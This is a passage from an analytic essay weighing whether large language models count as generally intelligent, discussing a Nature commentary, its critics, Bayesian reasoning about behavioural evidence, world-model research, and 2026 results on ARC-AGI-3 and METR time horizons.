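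Hendrycks and colleagues have a good answer on memory, though. They warn that even a model with 90% overall would be severely limited if it scored zero for storing memories, and they recommend looking at the whole profile. The total also depends on the method of averaging. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as sufficient ability across all the domains and compares models under formulas that give different weight to weak domains. GPT-5 gets 57% with an ordinary average. It gets 0% with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, because one of its scores is zero. A person with total amnesia would also get 0%, so the geometric mean is too harsh, but the ordinary average can hide a disabling weakness.

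### A comparison with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented. They give three people and one model a score out of 100 in five domains.

| Domain | Nurse | Translator | Engineer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 45 | 85 | 95 |
| Writing | 60 | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Science | 70 | 45 | 75 | 90 |
| Planning | 80 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Remembering new things | 75 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| **Average** | **65** | **61** | **62** | **67** |

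Everyone in this example agrees on the scores and on the general intelligence of the three people. The verdict on the model still depends on the standard:

| Standard | People who pass | The model |
|---|---|---|
| An average as high as one of the people's | All three | Passes |
| The middle human score or better in most domains | All three | Passes, with four of five |
| The lowest human score or better in every domain | All three | Fails on memory |
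| The middle human score or better in every domain | None | Fails on memory |
| The best human score or better in every domain | None | Fails on writing, planning and memory |

The composite and expert standards in the last two rows illustrate the commentary's argument, since they exclude all three people as well as the model. But the third standard excludes only the model. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a minimum ability in every domain can therefore agree with Chen and colleagues that an ordinary individual should set the standard and still reject their conclusion.

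Capping the points for each domain has a similar effect. If the middle human score in each domain earns full marks and higher scores earn nothing extra, the nurse gets 98%, the translator 91%, the engineer 88% and the model 83%. The model had the highest average in the first table and now has the lowest, because its surplus in mathematics no longer makes up for its poor memory.

Chen and colleagues could reply that the minimum depends on who is in the group. If a fourth person had amnesia and scored 5 for memory, the model would pass the third standard. This reply is fair, but with enough disabled people in the group, the minimum would fall to almost nothing in every domain, and a system that was bad at everything could pass. The exception for amnesia makes sense because the person has plenty of other abilities, so the decision depends on how much strength in one area can make up for weakness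 in another. The commentary gives no rule for this, and one can't be derived from the scores.

### Setting bodily skills aside

Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, argued that the Nature commentary changes its definition partway through. It begins with the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but when it answers the objection that LLMs have no body, it calls the demand for one an "anthropocentric bias". Story found this puzzling because a definition based on human tasks is itself anthropocentric. The commentary says that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story replied that such an alien could be intelligent without having AGI as the commentary defines it, because it would lack motor control, which he counts among the core human cognitive abilities.

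Will Conner, another commenter, noticed a related slip. The commentary's examples of the alien and a brain kept alive in a vat may persuade people that intelligence doesn't need a body, but the commentary has to show that *general* intelligence doesn't need one. Conner also objected to the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, because Hawking still had a body and acted on his own goals.

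The authors could have avoided the charge by saying at the start that motor skills aren't cognitive. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Morris and colleagues think that physical ability makes a system more general but don't require it. By contrast, one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties is the ability to produce outputs, including movements.

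Story's criticism of the wording seems right, but it only slightly weakens the conclusion. Most definitions of AGI leave out muscle control, and few people would change their minds about an LLM if someone attached it to a robot arm. Spatial understanding is a more serious problem. Hawking could lose control of his hands and still know whether a cup would fit on a shelf. His example is a good reason to ignore motor control, but not to ignore a model's inability to picture how objects fit together. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes.

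### Intelligence as a tangle of abilities

Patrick Gamez replied to Story that there is "something shifty about all characterizations of intelligence". *Turing cycles* similarly describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, and answers the question in the commentary's title with yes in one sense and no in another. It argues that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing.

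Psychologists use a single number for people because scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. They call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. You could safely assume that a person who excelled at mathematics would remember a conversation the next day, but a model can get full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. A single number is much less informative about such a model.

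*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. It concludes that failing an apparently obvious task doesn't by itself show that a model lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excelling at one kind of test doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

The commentary's claim is still meaningful despite this tangle. Health is also a mixture of many things, but doctors can still recognise a healthy person. Chen and colleagues similarly rely on clear cases when they contrast a human with a pocket calculator. But clear cases help most with things that resemble them, and an LLM doesn't closely resemble a human or a calculator. It has a far broader range of abilities than the calculator and a stranger mixture of strengths and weaknesses than almost any person.

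Agreeing on tasks in advance is one way to get a definite answer. AGI Society reports that Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Someone who prefers other tasks can still reject the result, but both sides would know beforehand what counted as success.

### The lack of economic gains

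Another objection is that a generally intelligent machine should have transformed the economy, and LLMs have not. Chen and colleagues answer that speed, efficiency and profitability are possible results of general intelligence and don't define it. According to Johnson, they also think industry leaders distort the question by demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual person.

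This answer is convincing as a point about definitions. An engineer stranded on an island is no less intelligent because he produces nothing anyone can buy. Hendrycks and colleagues give the opposite example of the iPhone, which has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues likewise want to judge a system by what it could do, because laws and social resistance can keep a capable system out of use.

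Prices also affect the economic gains from AI without affecting its intelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. A system that is too expensive to be useful to nearly any company now might therefore become valuable to most of them later, with no change in its abilities.

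The objection is harder to answer if its supporters treat economic gains as evidence of intelligence rather than part of its definition. A company that could buy a competent employee's work for a few dollars would have a strong reason to do so. If many companies try a model and keep using it only for small tasks under supervision, the model may well lack something that employees have. Most employers would similarly wonder about the abilities of an applicant who had failed at a long series of jobs.

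Developers can copy a model exactly, including anything it has learned, as Genewein and colleagues emphasise. If a model really matched a competent office worker, its copies together should eventually have a large economic effect. So it isn't enough for Chen and colleagues to point out that no individual is expected to transform an economy, since nobody can make a million copies of a person.

When that effect should appear is much less certain. Companies first have to reorganise their work, connect the model to their records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. In February 2026 ChatGPT was just over three years old, and the best models the commentary discussed had been available for only a few months. Disappointing gains by then were weak evidence against the commentary's claim, but the same result after ten years of cheap and widespread use would be much stronger evidence.

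## Whether good performance shows intelligence

Even if everyone agreed on a standard and an LLM met it, some philosophers would still deny that the LLM was intelligent, because they think intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on how good the answers are. Chen and colleagues infer general intelligence from behaviour, as people do with one another, so their conclusion depends on how strong that inference is.

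### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described an unintelligent machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test. Its programmers would list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When the interrogator typed a sentence, the machine would find the stored conversations that began with it, pick one at random and print the next line. After each reply from the interrogator, it would repeat the search using the whole conversation so far. The programmers could give the machine a consistent character by writing the replies that one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would give.

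Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know the method.

The example refutes the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block doesn't require an intelligent machine to work as a human does. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just like humans but processed information differently. He also accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. His argument therefore doesn't rule out intelligent LLMs.

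The lookup table would also need an impossible amount of storage. Block's rough estimate is 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that even 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10^400 entries. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that no machine could pass a Turing test by memorising its answers.

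Block replies that his machine, which looks up its replies in a table, only has to be logically possible, since one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. He is right about definitions, but Chen and colleagues use behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and an explanation that could never be true in practice hardly weakens that evidence. An LLM certainly isn't such a table. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful English sentences of 20 words. To store one reply to each, a model with a trillion parameters would have to fit a thousand replies into every parameter, so it must instead have methods that each cover many cases.

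Block also imagined a more practical machine, with a smaller table and some tricks like ELIZA's. He thought it might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread sentences. That is a realistic worry about short conversations, but no known set of conversational tricks can also prove theorems.

### Knowing where an answer came from

In comments at Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin used the lookup table to argue against the commentary. He also gave an argument that doesn't depend on the table. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that people had been making convincing imitations and that the shop might stock some.

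Maudlin thinks the same is true of conversation. Sensible answers are good evidence of a person's intelligence, unless the person is secretly reading them from a phone. If a computer gives the same answers as a person, an observer who credits only the person with intelligence isn't necessarily biased, because the observer knows something about where the answers came from. Maudlin would be more willing to credit an alien made of silicon with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved much as humans did.

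Maudlin is right that an inference to the best explanation should take account of everything relevant, including a system's history. But this principle doesn't settle what an LLM's history shows. At one point he writes that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but there he assumes that LLMs are unintelligent. Researchers have also begun to examine the internal workings of LLMs, much as a shopper who suspects that a piece of fruit is fake can cut it open.

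In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that people may reasonably attribute beliefs and knowledge to a system that seems to have them, unless they find a good reason not to. Maudlin's information, such as a system's history or its failure on similar tasks, could provide such a reason. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect memorised answers. Not every failure is a good reason for doubt, though. LLMs have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive words as a few larger chunks rather than as letters. Grzankowski and colleagues urge more caution about attributing consciousness, but the commentary's argument doesn't require a system to be conscious.

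### The same conversation as strong or weak evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes Maudlin's point more exact:

odds of intelligence afterwards = odds before × (chance of the performance if intelligent ÷ chance of the performance if unintelligent)

The ratio in brackets measures the strength of the evidence. In the table, all the chances are invented, and the odds before are even.

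| Performance | Chance if intelligent | Chance if unintelligent | Ratio | Probability of intelligence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible short chat with an unaided stranger | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99% |
| The same chat with a machine trained on human text | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| A new and correct proof from that machine | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% |

The chat is strong evidence that the stranger is intelligent but weak evidence that the machine is, because training on human text could produce pleasant conversation without much intelligence. So it can be rational to apply a double standard. But the proof is strong evidence of intelligence even in the machine, because an unintelligent system would almost never find it, though an intelligent one would often fail too.

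People also start from different odds. Someone who gives the machine a 1% chance of being intelligent would raise that to only 17% after the proof. A second proof would raise it to 80% if the evidence were independent, but would add much less if both proofs used the same trick or the developers had picked them out from among thousands of failed attempts. Similarly, a thousand friendly chats would add little to the first few. The commentary's evidence from many fields is more persuasive than a large amount of evidence from one, because a trick that works in conversation is unlikely to also work in mathematics and biology.

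Most of the disagreement is about the 2%. A critic might put it much higher, for example by arguing that the proof could have been in the training data or that proving theorems takes less intelligence than people assume.

### The letters to Nature

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to the commentary with a letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. Nature published it in February 2026, on page 792 of the same volume as the commentary. Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and Capraro studies human behaviour at the University of Milan-Bicocca. Marcus posted a longer version on his site as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

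The three argue that the commentary mistakes good test results for general intelligence. Developers now train models on the tests themselves or on similar material, so a high score from an unintelligent system is less surprising. They also cite research in which medical models remained accurate after testers removed key information from the questions. A model that answers correctly without that information can't have reached its answer by reasoning from it. This is a good reason to distrust those scores, but a much weaker objection when a model has proved something new.

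They also object more generally that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, even when they had never seen the photographs before. This didn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly. But sorting photographs is one narrow skill, and the commentary's argument depends on good performance across many kinds of task.

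A more recent experiment compared how LLMs and people judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to express doubt or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors take this as a sign that the models judge by what sounds plausible. The experiment revealed this important difference through behaviour, which is a reason to test LLMs on harder cases. It doesn't support the letter writers' claim that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the process behind it is intelligent. Under Bayes' rule, that claim would require every possible performance to be equally likely whether or not the process was intelligent.

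They also dismiss the solutions to Erdős problems as mostly a fast search through existing techniques. That was a fair description of many results in early 2026, but it has been harder to defend since the autumn, when, according to Patel, an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem.

On 9 April Nature published a second letter, from Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*. Vannacci objects that the commentary treats a person and an LLM as black boxes. People attribute intelligence to one another, he argues, because they have no other explanation of human behaviour, but they can already explain an LLM's behaviour sufficiently by the fact that developers built it to predict the next token. Establishing that an LLM is intelligent would require showing that next-token prediction can't fully account for what it does. In a longer Italian essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci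 adds that a system can be very complex without being mysterious.

This demand is too strong. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, people would fail Vannacci's test but still be intelligent. Knowing what developers trained a model to do also doesn't show how the model does it. A model might predict the last line of a proof by remembering it or by working through the argument, and "next-token prediction" describes both. Leon Bergen, one of the commentary's authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

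In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to accept an LLM's language as evidence of thought, because developers design LLMs to produce language that resembles the product of thought. This is convincing for conversation and consolation, but Salvaggio notes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of mathematics, because an imitation of a correct proof is itself a correct proof if it contains no errors.

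### Feser's conceptual objection

The philosopher Edward Feser rejects weighing evidence on this question. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he says that Chen and colleagues define intelligence so broadly that a mere simulation would qualify. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite. Feser thinks intelligence is essentially a set of connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Skill in mathematics or language, in his view, follows from intelligence but isn't its essence.

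Feser then compares AI to stage magic. However impressive a trick is, the audience knows without comparing hypotheses that it isn't real magic, because magicians use sleight of hand and illusion. Similarly, he argues, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better programs can only produce better simulations of intelligence.

Feser's criticism of the definition is fair, since the commentary relies on the word "cognitive" without explaining it. His analogy with magic is weaker. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but the two sides dispute whether a physical process can amount to reasoning. Neurons also respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than to meanings. Feser can answer that the human intellect is immaterial, as he argues elsewhere, but someone who doesn't believe this has little reason to accept that computers can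 only simulate intelligence.

Feser in effect assigns zero probability to LLMs being intelligent, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. His position is consistent, but nothing an LLM does could count for or against it.

### Parroting

The "stochastic parrot" objection is that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data, without understanding them, and must therefore fail on new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that LLMs now solve new problems in mathematics and detect patterns in fresh data. This answers the prediction of failure well, but the claim about understanding less completely, because "new" can mean several things.

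Sceptics often say that LLMs can interpolate, or fill in cases between their training examples, but can't extrapolate beyond them. A researcher replying at Leiter Reports pointed out that this distinction stops being useful when data have very many features, because almost every input, including easy ones, then requires extrapolation. If a new input has a 99% chance of falling within the familiar range on each of 1,000 independent features, its chance of falling within the range on all of them is about 0.004%. Another commenter thought that most human work, including most science, is interpolation anyway.

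Recent experiments have tested more specific versions of the objection. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) used tasks resembling small invented languages, in which the meaning of an instruction conflicted with familiar patterns of words. For example, the instructions might make a similarity in meaning irrelevant, though it would normally guide the choice of word. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. Even base models, which have only been pretrained, moved towards the answers that the meaning required. Familiar patterns still had a strong influence, and the paper doesn't claim that the models understand as humans do.

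*MemoReason* (2026) gave LLMs reasoning questions about real facts and then about fictitious ones. The models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions, so familiarity helps them considerably. But the researchers found that recalling memorised answers instead of reasoning was not the main cause of the drop, so familiar facts may help the models reason.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that reasoning models also gain information from their own words, which a parrot can't do. It concludes that the parrot metaphor no longer fits such models, though they still reason differently from people.

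The commentary therefore refutes the strong version of the objection, that LLMs only repeat and rearrange surface patterns, but not the weaker version, that they rely on familiar material more than a person of similar ability would.

### World models

Another objection is that LLMs have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has one if it can answer counterfactual questions about how things would turn out in a different situation. An LLM can easily predict what would happen if someone dropped a pillow instead of a glass.

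Block's machine satisfies this definition even though it has no intelligence. Its programmers could have stored good answers to questions about pillows and glasses, which would give it a world model by the commentary's standard. Ali Hasan noted at Daily Nous that the definition also conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. He complained that the commentary doesn't address it. A better answer has to consider what happens inside the model.

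Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so helps the system behave reliably in varied conditions, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets all four for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who uses it only to mop up milk.

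Information has an exact meaning here. If R is the internal state and z is the thing it may represent, then

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If a square on a game board is empty half the time, the uncertainty is one bit. If the internal state always reveals whether the square is empty, no uncertainty remains, so the state carries one bit of information about the square.

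The clearest evidence comes from a network trained only on written lists of moves in the board game Othello. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that the network's internal activity encodes the positions of the pieces, which a simple formula can read with over 99% accuracy. Researchers have found similar traces of geography and dates in Meta's model Llama 2.

Such traces show that information is present, but not that the model uses it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. In the Othello network, however, researchers changed the internal record of the board, and the network changed its moves. That meets the causal condition and makes it hard to deny that this network has a model of its small world. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the causal evidence as growing for world models but sparse for linguistic understanding.

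An LLM may also fail to use information it has. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) studied what happens when a prompt gives words new meanings and relations. The internal states of open models came to reflect the new meanings, but the models struggled to use them in later tasks. The leading reasoning models did better, though still imperfectly. A later paper, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), found that a few worked examples in the prompt can get models to use such representations, which suggests that the information was already available to them.

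The commentary's conclusion on world models is more convincing than its definition. Unlike a lookup table, LLMs probably have internal models of many parts of the world. But the evidence covers only particular subjects, and an LLM can represent a situation correctly without using that representation when it answers.

### Understanding only words

Critics also say that LLMs know only words, not what the words describe. The commentary answers that language is humanity's best tool for "capturing knowledge about reality". Salvaggio objects that text contains no knowledge until a reader interprets it. The Othello network is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim, since it recovered the state of the board from lists of moves that no human had interpreted for it.

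Some philosophers think words have meaning only if their user has contact with the world or belongs to a community of speakers. If they are right, an LLM's words might lack meaning of their own, however well it uses them. Chen and colleagues don't refute this view, but it is more about what words refer to than about whether a system can solve problems.

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, gave a more practical example on his blog. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. An LLM that learns from those opinions will miss the real reasons, and Leiter says LLMs do decide cases more like law students than like judges. One commenter replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, because law students are intelligent. Legal scholars have also written a great deal about judges' unstated motives,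 so the information isn't entirely missing from text. Still, some knowledge is never written down, and Leiter's example shows that LLMs can lack it even in a profession that works almost entirely with words.

The objection is also weaker against models that learn from images and sound. At Leiter Reports, Allin Cottrell passed on an example in which LLMs drew a possum well but misplaced the labels for its body parts. Another commenter thought this was an engineering problem, because developers had often built the visual part separately and attached it afterwards.

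### An alien kind of mind

In 2023 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compared ChatGPT to a "space alien" that could suddenly communicate in an eerily human way, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Chen and colleagues argue that different physical systems can have intelligence, in reply to people who think such a mind is too unlike a human one to count as intelligent. Block's Martian example supports their argument. An unfamiliar process isn't a reason to deny intelligence unless something about the process shows that it is unintelligent.

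The commentary's comparison with an alien who talks by radio is less helpful. Closer to Truth's *AI Mimics and AI Children* says that people would reasonably assume a sophisticated alien was conscious, "absent some special reason to think otherwise". The same condition should apply to intelligence. The alien would have developed its abilities without copying them from humans, so its sensible answers would be very hard to explain without intelligence. An LLM learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the same answers from it are weaker evidence of intelligence.

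A commenter at Leiter Reports said it isn't clear whether the intelligent thing would be the model, one conversation with it, or all the computers running it. With a person, we can use the body to decide. But the commentary is about what LLMs can do, and developers can test a model without deciding whether each conversation is a separate mind. The question would matter more for a claim about consciousness or rights.

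### Sceptics who retreat

Chen and colleagues also object that when an LLM succeeds at a task that was supposed to require intelligence, sceptics decide that the task didn't require it and name a harder one. A hypothesis that is adjusted to fit every result makes no predictions, so no result can refute it.

It is sometimes reasonable to stop treating a task as a test of intelligence after a machine succeeds at it. Many people once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess well. They learned something new about chess when they saw that a program could win by searching through millions of positions, and they changed their minds. Such a change is suspicious when the only reason is that a machine has succeeded.

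Bayes' rule also implies that someone who says an unintelligent system could pass almost any test can't then treat each new failure as strong evidence against intelligence. Suppose an intelligent system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If a sceptic gives an unintelligent system a 5% chance of passing, a pass favours intelligence by 18 to 1, and a failure counts against it by 9.5 to 1. If the sceptic later raises the 5% to 80%, a pass hardly matters, and a failure counts against intelligence by only 2 to 1.

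To escape the charge, a sceptic would have to name in advance a task that most competent people can do and an unintelligent LLM could not. The task should use new material that the model can't have memorised, and the sceptic should say what success would change. One commenter at Leiter Reports made a testable claim of this kind, writing that there was no reason to expect original proofs from LLMs. LLMs have since produced many, so that version of scepticism was wrong. The commenter could still doubt that LLMs are intelligent, but would need a different reason.

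Maudlin can't avoid the problem in the same way, because he doesn't think any performance would be enough. When another commenter asked whether output alone could ever persuade him, he answered, "No, of course not." He would have to say which discoveries about a model's internal processes would change his mind. The Othello experiments suggest what such evidence might look like, since they distinguish a system that tracks a situation from one that has only stored replies. Similarly, Chen and colleagues would have to say which failures would make them withdraw their claim.

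## Whether the abilities said to be missing are still missing

In March 2025, the AAAI panel listed what AI systems lacked: long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and the ability to deal with the physical world. Rossi and Marcus would add reliability. Models have since become much better at planning and causal reasoning, at least in tests with clear rules. They are still poor at retaining what they learn, and they still occasionally fail at tasks that should be very easy.

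### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzle test, requires several of these abilities in one task. The player gets an abstract two-dimensional game with no instructions, and has to act and watch what changes to work out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes relative to that baseline, so a model that tries everything until something works will score badly.

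Earlier in 2026 the leading models failed almost completely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps. The results varied with how much reasoning the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserved reasoning |
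|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra, run at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's staff had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need far more exploration than a person.

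### Why the harness mattered so much

OpenAI had explained the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping the oldest part, used compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, these changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%.

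The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the 99.9%. The headline is only partly right. The second harness gives no hints about the games and preserves Astra's own earlier thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help but scored only 38.3%, so much of the improvement must have come from the model, although the two scores come from different sets of games.

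People who played the games could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the 99.9% score is the fairer comparison with humans. ARC Prize also has a reasonable case for the standard harness, because it is the same for every company's model and lets the model decide what to write down. The organisation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Astra's score of 62.7% suggests that it often failed to write down something it would need later.

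Even the lower score is probably good by human standards. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline leaves out people who never finished a level, which may partly explain why that average is so low.

Astra was much less cost-efficient than the human players. Its best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid the players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

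### Causal reasoning

The AAAI chapter on embodied AI argues that systems that learn passively typically pick up correlations, whereas an agent that acts can test a causal model and revise it. A falling barometer, for instance, goes with storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Someone who only watches the barometer may never discover this, but could find out at once by pushing the needle.

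ARC-AGI-3 requires this kind of testing, and Astra recorded what it found in its notes. In one game, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of several moving parts and the order in which to change them. In a separate trial, where ARC Prize let it run code, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find its way, another for combat, a third to predict the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

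ARC Prize concludes that Astra "clears this bar" for building causal models, but also notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. That makes causes much easier to find. A player may need to press a button only once if it always has the same effect. Researchers testing a drug that raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60% need nearly 400 patients in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Astra's success in the games doesn't show how well it would design such a trial or notice that the groups differed from the start.

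General intelligence surely requires some causal reasoning, since a person who couldn't tell what their own actions did would be helpless. The panel was right to treat its absence as serious. The evidence from these games indicates that AI systems now have some causal reasoning, but it doesn't show how far that ability extends.

### Keeping what it learns

Astra's shorthand disappears when the task ends. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cites this as a reason not to call the model AGI, because the model can't build on its inventions from one task to the next. Its parameters don't change while it plays, so everything the model learns has to be stored in the harness.

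Two essays from 2025 treat this as the central problem. *Continual Learning* argues that the zero Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing memories left forecasters with no trend to extend. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that a large stock of slowly learned skills isn't general intelligence, and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

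Astra's results undermine part of the second argument, because the model learned unfamiliar games with less experience than people needed. But the games were small, and ARC Prize's participants attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. Learning a trade takes years and requires remembering early lessons while working on later ones. A summary of recent reasoning is a poor substitute for remembering those lessons.

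Learning speed was also disputed at Daily Nous, where Elisa Freschi criticised the commentary's comparison of LLMs to a chess master who learns slowly but plays equally well. She argued that infants learn a language from so little speech that they must be recognising patterns, while an LLM depends on the sheer amount of data. David Duffy replied that a difference in data doesn't make the two processes incommensurable, but Joshua Harris thought the difference was strong evidence that they are.

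They were discussing the data a model needs before anyone uses it. ARC-AGI-3 measures how much more experience a trained model needs to learn something new. A child needs far less initial data than a model does, but Astra then learns from less experience than most adults need, at least in these games. Chen and colleagues can now give a better answer than the example of the chess master. Instead of arguing that slow learning doesn't matter, they can point to a leading model that has learned something new quickly.

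The lack of lasting memory is harder to dismiss. METR, the evaluator that studied Anthropic's progress, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the people in its human comparisons resemble new employees or freelancers, who lack an experienced colleague's background. New employees gain that background by remembering their work. Without continual learning, a model still resembles a capable new employee after a thousand days, apart from whatever notes its users keep for it. This seems compatible with general intelligence, as amnesia is in a person, but it would make the model a poor replacement for most experienced staff.

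### Planning over hours and days

According to the AAAI chapter on AI agents, which its chairs were writing in late 2024, researchers had not fully achieved their old goal of autonomous systems capable of long-term reasoning. METR's measurements are the best evidence of progress since then. METR gives models software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

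For a 1,000-hour task, METR wants work that can't easily be split up, not a thousand separate one-hour problems. An example is debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. A long time horizon is therefore some evidence of planning, though it doesn't mean the model works unattended for that many hours.

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
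| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | Just over 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and the 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the last figure, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few long tasks.

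In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon and doesn't take the point estimate literally. In January she had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, while a systematic error in the times recorded for humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

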